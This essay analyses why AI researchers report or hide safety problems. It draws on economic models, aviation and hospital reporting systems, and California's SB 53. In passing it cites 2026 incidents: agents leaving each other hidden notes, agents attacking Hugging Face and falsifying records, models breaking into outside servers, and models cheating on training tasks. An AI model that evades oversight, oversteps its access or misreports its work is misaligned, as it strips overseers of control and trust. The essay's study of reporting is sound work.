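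Priya acts on her estimates of these numbers, and scientists seem to overestimate how harshly their colleagues will judge them. But reassurance won't persuade everyone to report a problem, because some people who keep quiet have correctly predicted how others would react. In the laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how others would react were accurate on average.

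### Conscience and delay

Most people also care whether a stranger gets hurt. Let H be the harm that a report would prevent, and w the weight Priya gives to other people's losses compared with her own. She now reports when r is less than p × c + w × H. In the example where she kept quiet, r exceeded p × c by 2. If her report would prevent harm of 100, she will report as long as she gives strangers' losses more than 2% of the weight she gives her own.

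That is a low bar, but it assumes that somebody will act on the report. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, the bar rises to 20%. When executives dismiss a warning, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the Hugging Face attack, everyone who hears of it has less reason to report the next problem, even if the executives punish nobody.

Some people clearly report wrongdoing for moral reasons. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers from various industries and found that at least 87% had apparently acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43% to 57% damaged their career prospects, so many of them would have had better careers if they had kept quiet. However, the sample came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so it leaves out people who weighed the same risks and said nothing.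 Only 20% to 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing, so most were not in Priya's position of having to report herself.

Conscience may also fail to motivate researchers when a report would be easiest to act on, because a flaw in one training task looks minor until a model attacks someone. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research in which material incentives mattered more to people who had no internal motivation to report, for example because the misconduct seemed minor.

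The longer Priya waits, the harder it is to report, because she will have to explain the delay as well as the flaw. Suppose each week of delay adds 1 to r while c stays at 40. After four weeks r is 14, and on career grounds alone she reports only if the chance of discovery is above 35%. The harm to others may also be growing, but this gives her more reason to report only if she can still prevent some of that harm. Once the model has finished training on her task, she may decide that it is too late to do much good. A developer that wants early reports could promise not to count the first few days after someone notices a problem as delay.

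### Candour at the expense of care

Lowering r gives Priya less reason to avoid making a flaw if she knows that her employer will forgive one she reports.

Suppose she can check her task before anyone uses it. The check lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 10%, but the time and trouble it takes are a loss of 0.7 to her. The chance that someone discovers a hidden flaw is 20%, c is still 40, and she again thinks only of her career.

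| Penalty for reporting | What she does about a flaw | What a flaw costs her | What the check saves her | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hides it | 8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 8 | Reports it | 8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 5 | Reports it | 5 | 0.5 | No |

(At 8 she has nothing to gain either way, and the table assumes that she then tells the truth. A penalty of 7.9 would settle the matter.)

The middle row shows the main idea of *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In the model, an authority examines a fraction of the population and punishes anyone it catches. It offers people who confess a fixed penalty equal to the average penalty they would face if they kept quiet. The average penalty for breaking the rules stays the same, so the same people break them, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. The scheme also benefits people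 who dislike risk, because they can confess and face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

If a developer cut the penalty to 5, researchers would be more candid but less careful, and the developer might still be better off. Out of 100 tasks, the first rule produces 10 flaws, all of them hidden, and the third produces 20, all of them reported. If the developer can repair a reported flaw before it does any harm, it should prefer the 20 reported flaws. Care matters more when harm comes too fast for a report to help, as it might when Lena runs a hacking test behind a single barrier.

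Kaplow and Shavell's result assumes that people know what they have done and how likely the authority is to catch them. It also assumes that examinations are accurate, that confessions cost nothing to process, and that fines cost society nothing to impose. They relax some of these assumptions. When confessions are expensive to process and the offence is trivial, as with improper left turns, self-reporting may not be worthwhile. Many small confessions would have created the same problem for Anthropic's reviewers, who were already dismissing too many warnings about training tasks.

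Errors are a bigger worry in an AI lab. In the basic model, the authority makes the penalty for concealment as large as possible, which does no harm because nobody incurs it. But if examiners make mistakes, some people are punished for concealment, and as Kaplow and Shavell point out in a footnote, they are all innocent, because every guilty person has already confessed. Priya might not have noticed her flaw, and an investigator who found it later would struggle to tell whether she had missed it or hidden it. A harsh penalty for hiding problems therefore requires good evidence that the person knew about them.

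The right discount also depends on how likely discovery was. If c is 40, a researcher who faces a 20% chance of discovery should receive a penalty of 8, and one who faces a 90% chance should receive 36. So a researcher who comes forward before any alarm deserves far more leniency than one who does so after investigators have started reading her logs. A developer with poor monitoring also loses very little deterrence by being lenient. If it catches only 2% of hidden flaws, the average penalty for hiding one is 0.8, which gives researchers little reason to be careful.

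A single discount can't suit everybody, though. If Priya knows her flaw has only a 5% chance of being discovered, her expected penalty for hiding it is 2, so she will turn down an offer to report it for a penalty of 8. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason people don't report in practice, along with discounts being too small and people underestimating their risk of getting caught.

US prosecutors offer companies leniency of this kind. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise, the Justice Department set up a programme in 2024 that creates a presumption against prosecuting a company that reports itself promptly and meets other conditions. The company must report within 120 days of receiving an internal complaint, and it can qualify even if the whistleblower reached the department first. That is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's formula,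 since prosecutors may already have the evidence when the company reports. But it gives a company a reason to act on a complaint even if it suspects that prosecutors already know.

Early reports can also limit the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in passing, with the example of a toxic spill, and leave it out of their main model. The model therefore probably understates the case for leniency towards researchers.

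### When a warning would stop a training run

An employer usually wants bad news so that it can act on it, often by stopping the work. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied how this affects people's willingness to speak up.

In their model, an employer can't see how hard an employee works on a project, so it pays her based on the outcome. Partway through, she privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and can tell the employer. If the employer's response doesn't affect the outcome, the employer doesn't have to pay her extra to be honest. For example, it might license another company's technology in case the project fails. The project still runs to the end and her pay still depends on the outcome, so she has no reason to lie about its chances.

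If the employer cancels the project after a warning, nobody finds out how it would have ended. That outcome was the employer's only evidence of how well the researcher worked, so a researcher who did a poor job can conceal it by giving a warning. To keep researchers both careful and honest, the employer has to pay the most for success, less for a warning that leads to cancellation, and the least for a failure that came without warning.

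In an invented example, a researcher called Dana sets up training runs for a developer. If she works carefully, 50% of the runs have a 90% chance of success, 30% have a 40% chance, and 20% have a 10% chance. If she is careless, only 20% have a 90% chance, 30% still have a 40% chance, and 50% have a 10% chance. The developer gains 100 from a success and loses 100 from a failure. Careful work takes effort that Dana values at 6, so it must raise her expected bonuses by at least 6 to be worth her while.

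| | Stop only the 10% runs | Stop the 40% runs too |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 25 | 40 |
| Bonus for a warning that stops the run | 2.5 | 16 |
| Bonus for failure without warning | 0 | 0 |
| Average bonus if Dana is careful | 14.75 | 26 |
| Average bonus if Dana is careless | 8.75 | 20 |

The warning bonus has to match what Dana could expect to earn by saying nothing. If a run has a 10% chance of success and the success bonus is 25, she could expect 2.5. If the developer also wants to hear about runs with a 40% chance, it has to pay much more for warnings. This benefits a careless researcher, who has more bad runs to warn about, so the developer has to raise the success bonus as well.

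A run with a 40% chance of success loses the developer 20 on average. Such runs are 30% of the total, so stopping them saves an average of 6 across all runs, but it adds 11.25 to the average bonus. The developer does better to let them continue, even though it expects to lose money on each one.

That policy is hard to keep to. Once Dana admits that a run has only a 40% chance of success, the developer would rather stop it. She would then get 2.5 instead of the 10 she could expect from letting it run, so if she expects this she will say that everything is fine. The developer therefore has to commit in advance to stopping fewer runs than it will later want to. Levitt and Snyder show that it could do this by leaving the decision to her. If she gets 2.5 for stopping a run, Dana would stop the 10% runs and continue the others, as the developer originally wanted. An employer that can't make such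 a commitment may do better not to ask for warnings.

This advice is sensible when a failed run would only waste money. It is risky when a run might hurt someone, because the losses in Levitt and Snyder's model all fall on the employer. If Dana's model might attack a stranger's servers, a promise to let doubtful runs continue would put that person's property at risk. If failure costs 200 once that harm is included, stopping the 40% runs saves 24 per run, more than twice the extra bonuses. A developer could promise to be patient with disappointing runs while keeping the right to stop dangerous ones at once, though it would have to convince its staff that it could tell the two apart.

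It could also recover some of the evidence that a cancellation destroys. Developers can save copies of a model during training, so another team could examine the last copy, or continue the run in isolation, to check whether Dana's warning was sound. The check would take computing time and people, and it wouldn't always give a clear answer. But it would protect her from the suspicion that she had stopped a good run needlessly, and make it harder for a careless colleague to use a warning as cover.

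Who gives the warning also matters. Levitt and Snyder note that independent auditors can report bad news freely because they didn't cause it, at least until they miss a problem themselves and have a reason to hide it. Marek, who only monitors tests, has no bonus that depends on Dana's run. When Anthropic threw away three days of a model's training because of signs of cheating, someone like Marek could conclude that warnings work, while someone in Dana's place might have noticed mainly that a colleague lost three days because of a warning.

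Some people need no reward to report a problem. Levitt and Snyder point out that airline pilots have a strong reason to report a fault, because they will be on the plane. AI researchers seldom face such direct danger from the systems they test.

### Several witnesses

Often more than one person knows about a problem. In May 2026, for example, a whole team at OpenAI noticed the agents' notes. Each witness can then hope that somebody else will speak up. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a simple game.

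Suppose n colleagues see the same problem. Anyone who reports it loses k, and every colleague gains b if at least one of them reports, where b is larger than k. They decide separately, and each stays silent with the same probability, q. A colleague who reports gets b − k for certain. One who stays silent gets b unless the other n − 1 are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1).

If reporting were always the better choice, everyone would report, and then each would prefer to save the cost. If silence were always better, nobody would report, and then each would prefer to step in. So the two must be worth the same:

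b − k = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q^(n−1) = k/b, and therefore q = (k/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n stay silent is q^n, or (k/b)^(n/(n−1)). If reporting costs a quarter of what each witness gains, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

A lone witness would certainly report the problem, but as the number of witnesses grows, the chance that nobody reports it rises toward 25%.

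*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but that larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which contradicts it. The researchers explain this pattern by assuming that people's choices are partly random. Even a little randomness can have a large effect in a big group. If each of ten witnesses reports 25% of the time instead of 14%, the chance that nobody does falls from 21% to 6%. However, the players had little to lose, and people may behave less randomly when their job depends on the choice.

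The game has other solutions, in which one particular person reports and the rest rely on her. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach these without coordination, but an employer can provide it by making one named person responsible for reporting. This is a good argument for a clear on-call rule, provided the named person has some protection, since she now bears the whole burden of reporting.

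Witnesses could also share the burden of reporting by doing it together. Weesie and Franzen analysed a version in which everyone who volunteers splits the burden equally. Their model predicts more volunteering, though large groups still do too little. If witnesses can see what the others do, they also have to decide when to act. In Weesie's model in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994), each waits for someone else to go first, while the delay makes everyone worse off. For example, ten researchers who read the same worrying thread in a chat channel could wait a week for one of the others to report it.

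More witnesses also make a leak more likely. Suppose each colleague who knows about Priya's flaw has a 3% chance of leaking it. With two colleagues, the chance of a leak is about 6%. With ten, it is 26%, just above the point at which she reports when r is 10 and c is 40. Additional witnesses therefore give the person who made the mistake more reason to report it, even though they give everyone else less reason to do so. The actual chance that someone in an AI lab will leak is unknown, and a developer lowers it by frightening staff out of talking to outsiders.

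### What the models leave out

All these models assume that the researcher knows she has found a problem, but real warning signs are less clear. Suppose there is a probability m that what Priya has seen is a real flaw, and a penalty of 2 for a false alarm that wastes her colleagues' time. Even with the gentle penalty of 5 and a 20% chance of discovery, she now reports only if m is above 40%. At exactly 40%, her expected loss from reporting is 2 for the possible flaw plus 1.2 for the possible false alarm, which equals her expected loss of 3.2 from hiding it. The staff who saw odd messages at OpenAI in May and June may have been well under 40% confident that the problem was real. Leniency towards false alarms helps people in that position much more than leniency towards mistakes.

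A researcher may also be sure of the facts but unsure whether they count as wrongdoing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model, at clear risk to others, without breaking any existing law. An employee who knew of such a release might not know whom to tell or whether the law would protect her.

Loyalty could count as part of r, but a single number doesn't show how loyalty affects Priya's decision. A report about her own task mostly hurts her, while a report about a shared project hurts colleagues she is close to. Beri and Baker list social pressure among the obstacles whistleblowers often had to overcome. Loyalty can also lead a researcher to report, if she thinks a warning now will spare her team something much worse.

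Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, which could encourage or discourage them from reporting a problem. Suppose Priya's shares are worth $1 million, and she expects a report to lower their value by 5% and a later scandal to lower it by 30%. Reporting costs her $50,000. Hiding the problem costs her $60,000 on average if the chance of a scandal is 20%, but only $30,000 if it is 10%. Whether the shares encourage her to report therefore depends on how likely she thinks a scandal is. If she plans to sell them next month, she may care only about keeping the problem quiet until then. Daniel Kokotajlo had to give up equity to be free to criticise OpenAI, which made speaking out expensive for him whatever its effect on the share price.

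Rivalry between developers makes it riskier for a researcher to give a warning that would stop a run, because managers will resent a lost week more if a competitor is a week behind. Dana may also keep quiet for moral reasons if she believes that the competitor is less careful than her employer and that stopping the run would therefore put strangers in more danger. She would be relying on a guess about safeguards she has probably never seen, and keeping quiet would also help her career.

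## Reporting in aviation and medicine when punishment changes

The models predict that people will report more of their mistakes if reporting is less risky for them. Aviation authorities and hospitals have tried reducing that risk, and some counted the reports before and after. In a few places the risk increased instead, and reports fell.

### How American pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit the ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. According to a newsletter from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), another airline had already told its own pilots about the hazard but had no way to tell pilots elsewhere.

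The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to fix this. But it also disciplines pilots, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes its admission that this role would have discouraged them from trusting the new system. So the FAA pays for ASRS, and NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, has run it since April 1976. It works like this:

1. A pilot, an air traffic controller or anyone else involved sends NASA an account of what happened.
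2. Analysts who have worked as pilots or controllers read it, and may contact the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA removes the name. It returns the part of the form that carried the name, stamped with the date, so the reporter has proof of having filed.
4. NASA puts a summary in a public database and alerts the authorities to hazards.

Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, but only 20% of reports got a follow-up call and a place in the database. Reports were reaching record numbers, and the budget had not grown since 1997.

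The pilot gets two kinds of protection. By law, the FAA can't use the report, or anything learned from it, to punish anyone. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a guide to the regulations, lists accidents and criminal offences as exceptions. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, for example from radar, its policy is normally to waive the fine or suspension as long as the pilot wrote to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in five years.

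The second protection gives even a selfish pilot a reason to file a report, because the stamped slip works as insurance. This protection is also more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's formula, under which someone likely to be caught should get only a small reduction in the penalty.

Neither protection covers accidents, so ASRS mostly collects reports of close calls. A similar system for AI would have protected the OpenAI staff who noticed agents leaving each other notes in May 2026, but not anyone whose model had already broken into someone else's servers.

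### Denmark removes confidentiality, then restores it

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of voluntary safety reports. Airlines complained, and in 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007).

Danish air traffic controllers were also keeping quiet about incidents. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* attributes this to fear of punishment, particularly among controllers who were partly to blame when two aircraft came too close. In 2000, the head of the controllers' association explained on national television what stopped them from reporting, and members of parliament asked to hear more. Parliament changed the law unanimously, and the new reporting system began in August 2001.

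A Danish air traffic controller who reports an event within 72 hours is now safe from prosecution and discipline based on that report. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who leaks the reporter's name commits an offence, and so does a controller who fails to report.

At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. Most of the investigators still work as controllers, which makes colleagues trust them more. The investigators give management a controller's name in cases of gross negligence or substance abuse, or if the event suggests the controller is no longer competent. Management may then retrain the controller or withdraw their certificate. SKYbrary stresses that the purpose is never to punish, but a controller who can no longer work might still see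 it as punishment.

The law also makes it risky to stay silent when someone else saw the mistake. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only by reporting it too. In terms of Priya's decision, Denmark lowered the penalty for reporting and raised the penalty for hiding, and discovery was more likely because a pilot might report first.

GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators, says that Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. That increase probably overstates the reform's effect. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned aircraft that came closer together than the rules allow, and reports of that kind roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned things that controllers had not previously bothered to report, or had not dared to.

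Even the tripling can't be credited to immunity alone, because Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality and compulsory reporting at the same time, and Naviair briefed its controllers at length about the new system. No comparable group of controllers stayed under the old rules. According to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, pilots filed over 75% more reports under the new system than they had voluntarily before. But reporting had become compulsory for them too. The drop after 1997 is better evidence that confidentiality matters, because the duty to report didn't change that year.

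The reform lasted. Denmark received 3,617 reports from all of aviation in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year when Christensen presented in 2007.

It is harder to tell whether flying became safer. Early reports revealed many cases of aircraft straying, or nearly straying, onto a runway. The regulator traced the problem mainly to private pilots at one airport with a complicated layout, and began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private flying rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The rise may only mean that the campaign led pilots to notice and report more cases. The later fall is more encouraging, because the total number of reports stayed roughly level. However, private pilots in particular may have lost interest in reporting.

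### Why a good team can have a bad record

A manager who didn't know about the new law might see reports rise from 15 to 980 and think the controllers had become dangerously careless. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, had the same difficulty interpreting reports in hospitals.

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found higher rates of drug errors in hospital units where staff thought better of their nurse manager's coaching, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. She compared eight units at two hospitals, where investigators spent six months looking for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

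Her explanation was that staff in those units were more willing to admit errors. If one unit makes 20 errors and admits 80% of them, while another makes 30 and admits 30%, the first will have 16 errors on record and the second will have 9. The first unit will appear to make almost twice as many errors even though it makes fewer.

The correlation between error rates and the manager's coaching depended on how investigators learned of the errors, which supports this explanation. It was 0.79 for errors known only because staff had volunteered them, but 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that investigators had also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had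 hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial".

Eight units is a very small sample, though, and only 55% of staff returned the survey. Their answers about whether mistakes were held against them had a weaker link to the error rate, and that link could have been due to chance. Edmondson accepts that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they let others see.

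A rise in reports doesn't prove that staff have become more honest or more careless. A second count that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty helps show which is true. Edmondson could compare reports with patient charts, and an AI developer can compare them with its logs. If staff report twice as many problems while regular searches of the logs keep finding the same number, the staff have probably become more candid. Anthropic's search of 481 million records shows that such searches are possible, though they miss whatever the searchers don't know to look for.

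The differences between units also suggest that a company-wide promise may matter less than a researcher's own manager. One team at an AI developer could report every odd result while another team, under the same written policy, reports none.

### Admitting fault at the University of Michigan

The risk of lawsuits also gives hospitals a reason to keep quiet about errors. In July 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found a medical error. If it found no error, it explained why and, if necessary, defended itself in court.

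*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before the programme with those after it was fully running in February 2003. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and discharges, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The health system also spent about 60% less on claims, relative to its revenue.

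The fall in claims may have had other causes. The study by Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospital. Michigan had passed a law in 1994 limiting malpractice suits, and claims were falling across the state. The health system employed most of its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could make promises that a hospital with independent doctors could not. Some of the researchers worked for the health system. The study is fairly good evidence that a hospital can admit its errors without being overwhelmed by lawsuits, but much weaker evidence that admitting them prevents lawsuits.

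In a later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with others that had not. They found better trends in claims and legal costs at some of the adopting hospitals and worse trends at none. However, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) reanalysed the results in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* and say they found three serious statistical flaws. Because its conclusions are disputed, the later study does little to make up for the lack of a comparison in the first.

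Michigan's staff also reported more incidents to the department that handled claims, even though that department was now telling patients about errors. The number rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. But it had already risen from 360 in 1998 to its 2001 level before the programme began, and the largest jump came in 2005, two years after the programme was fully in place. Something else, perhaps an easier way of filing reports, may have caused much of the increase.

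The programme protected individuals mainly by settling in the hospital's name, so Michigan's doctors and nurses rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. An AI developer could do much the same by compensating a victim promptly and keeping its engineers out of the settlement. Michigan's experience also suggests that admitting fault, which lawyers often advise companies against, can cost less than the lawyers fear, at least when the admission comes with an offer of money.

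### When a report leads to court

In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors put three air traffic controllers on trial, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reported incidents then fell by half, according to a Flightglobal article by Moxon. The figure comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which was arguing against such prosecutions at the time. If the figure is right, the trial was enough to discourage people from reporting incidents, even though the controllers were not punished.

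Dekker and Laursen (2007) say in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* that elsewhere, too, reports to a confidential system drop sharply or stop when courts threaten to expose its contributors.

In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported her mistake. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to probation. Prosecutors pointed to the warnings she had missed. Vaught said nurses at the hospital routinely overrode the safeguards on the drug cabinet, as she had done. If she was right, a hospital with a just culture would treat the override as a bad habit to correct, though missing several warnings in a row is harder to excuse.

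The American Nurses Association had warned that prosecuting medical errors could discourage people from reporting them. The Dutch and Danish figures make this plausible, but a change in nurses' reporting after 2022 would be hard to trace to one verdict, because hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic. Neither the American nor the Danish aviation system would have protected a pilot or controller in Vaught's position, since both exclude accidents. Her conviction shows what can happen to someone who admits a fatal mistake. Frightened nurses might also stop admitting near misses, although the case doesn't show that doing so would put them in danger.

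### The case for punishing carelessness

Prosecutors can reply that people take more care when they might be punished. GAIN Working Group E quotes the view, from a 1962 American model criminal code, that the threat of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". It also quotes the opposing view that a threat can't deter careless people because they are unaware of the risk.

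That reply is only partly right. Lena may not know that the barrier around her test leaks, but she knows whether she has checked it, and fear of punishment could make her check. The same fear could also make her hide the leak if she finds it too late. The aviation counts can't show which effect is larger, because they measure how many mistakes people reported, not how careful people were.

Victims have a different complaint. The Danish press and public can see only anonymous summaries of the reports, so a passenger who was nearly in a collision will never learn from them who was responsible. Michigan promised openness, but the number of patients it compensated fell from about 53 a year to 32. Kachalia and colleagues suggest there may have been fewer injuries, or that some patients were satisfied with an honest explanation and an apology. They acknowledge the fall could also raise doubts about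 whether staff disclosed every error.

Nobody running these systems seems to want complete forgiveness. GAIN Working Group E thinks that employees themselves would find a blanket amnesty unjust, because a small number of unsafe acts are reckless or malicious. It is hard to write the exceptions so that honest people still feel safe. Alaska Airlines told staff that reporting an error would generally not lead to discipline, except for a "series of errors" showing a general lack of care, and it defined a series as "anything over one". Managers were supposed to use their judgement, but an employee who had already reported one mistake could reasonably hesitate to report a second.

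New Zealand's regulator tried to penalise only recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report. An AI developer's promise of leniency would have the same weakness if a prosecutor could ignore it.

### What a system for AI would need

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways. According to NASA, the railway regulator signs agreements with the companies that take part. AI developers could join a similar system one at a time, although those with the most to report might join last.

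Such a system would need to send reports to someone who understands the technology and can't punish the reporter. METR has the knowledge, but it depends on developers for access, and OpenAI decided which questions METR could ask about the Hugging Face attack. Researchers who reported to a state attorney general would be confessing to an office that might sue their employer. The UK's AI Security Institute is a better fit because its main job is testing models, though it also needs the companies' cooperation.

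Staff would also have to agree on what to report. Where the rules set a minimum distance between aircraft, Danish controllers don't have to decide whether two of them were worryingly close, though they do have to judge where no minimum applies. Denmark gave each profession its own list of reportable events, and the controllers' list translates surprisingly well:

| What Danish controllers must report | A possible equivalent in AI work |
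|---|---|
| Aircraft come too close, with no avoiding action | An agent reaches a real outside system but does no damage |
| An aircraft departs from its clearance | An agent uses a method that its instructions ruled out |
| Someone departs from procedure | A reviewer approves a training task without the required check |
| Surveillance equipment fails | A test runs with its monitor switched off |
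| Communications fail | An alert never reaches the staff on call |

AI developers have plenty of events to report. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks in one review, and California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. A reporting system for AI is more likely to lack people to read the reports. If the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) could fully process only a fifth of the reports it received, an AI equivalent would need a budget that grew with the number of reports.

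Air traffic controllers and nurses reported more when conditions were right, even though they don't share the danger as pilots do. AI researchers usually don't share it either, so this is probably not a serious obstacle to their reporting.

Anonymity is a bigger problem. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders, and near misses in the air resemble one another, so removing a name and a flight number hides a controller fairly well. Only a few companies train frontier models. If a report described an unusual failure in a new kind of training, other specialists could guess the company, and the reporter's manager could guess who wrote it. The organisation receiving the reports might have to withhold details until it had several similar cases, which would delay the warning.

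The details in a report might also be trade secrets. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, so before using the reporting system, its staff would want a written right to share such information with it. Pilots rarely have this worry, because a rival airline would gain little from a description of a bad landing.

A shared reporting system could have helped companies respond sooner to the break-ins during Irregular's tests. If an employee at Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI had noticed a model online and filed a report, the other two companies could have checked their own tests without waiting for a public announcement. But Anthropic's staff didn't discover their model's January break-in until August, so they couldn't have reported it before then. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' notes in May could have reported what it saw. Other developers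 could then have looked for the same behaviour in their own agents, even if OpenAI had done nothing about it.

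## Laws, company rules and staff testimony on reporting AI dangers

The OpenAI team that saw agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 could have told someone outside the company, but they had little reason to feel safe doing so under American law. Some laws require developers to report certain incidents to the government, and others bar developers from punishing employees who report dangers. These two kinds of law don't cover the same events, and a researcher who assumes they do could lose their job.

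### What California requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, contains both kinds of rule. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). "Large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have extra duties.

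A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
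- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

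The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI's clearest reason to report it under these rules would have been deception, since METR and Redwood's investigators found that agents had falsified some of their records. OpenAI would have had to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could reasonably disagree. The notes in May would have given the company little reason to consider that question.

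The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, which is lenient towards a developer that doesn't look for incidents. Anthropic's models broke into an outside organisation in January 2026, and Anthropic's staff found out in August. Even if that break-in had met the definition, the 15 days would have started in August.

Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. They send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. If they break these rules, fail to report an incident or mislead the public about their framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

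Members of the public can also report critical incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without names, so outsiders may learn the number of incidents but little about each one.

### Whom California protects

SB 53 places the duty to report on the developer, not on individual researchers. It gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Marek, who monitors tests in the invented case, almost certainly qualifies, but Priya, who writes training tasks, may not. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety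 team, and that a court may have to decide.

Covered employees can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem, and they don't have to try their manager first.

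That list doesn't include METR, journalists or friends at other labs. In the invented case, Marek described a break-in to an outside evaluator and lost his job for sharing confidential logs. SB 53 wouldn't have helped him, though it might have if he had given the same account to the attorney general.

Priya has a narrower protection under an older California law, which covers all employees who reasonably believe their employer has broken the law. SB 53 made this protection more useful by giving developers new legal duties, which means employees can report more kinds of violations. If Priya has good reason to think her employer missed the 15-day deadline, she can safely tell the state. Contractors have neither protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

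Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any director accused in the report. The updates should encourage reporting, since people are less willing to report a problem if they expect nobody to act.

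However, LawAI points out that an employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but can sue over retaliation only if she had *reasonable cause* for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as intended, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 when her manager punishes her. In a team of six, the details of the report may be enough to identify her.

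### What a researcher with an early worry can use

California's rules treat common situations roughly like this:
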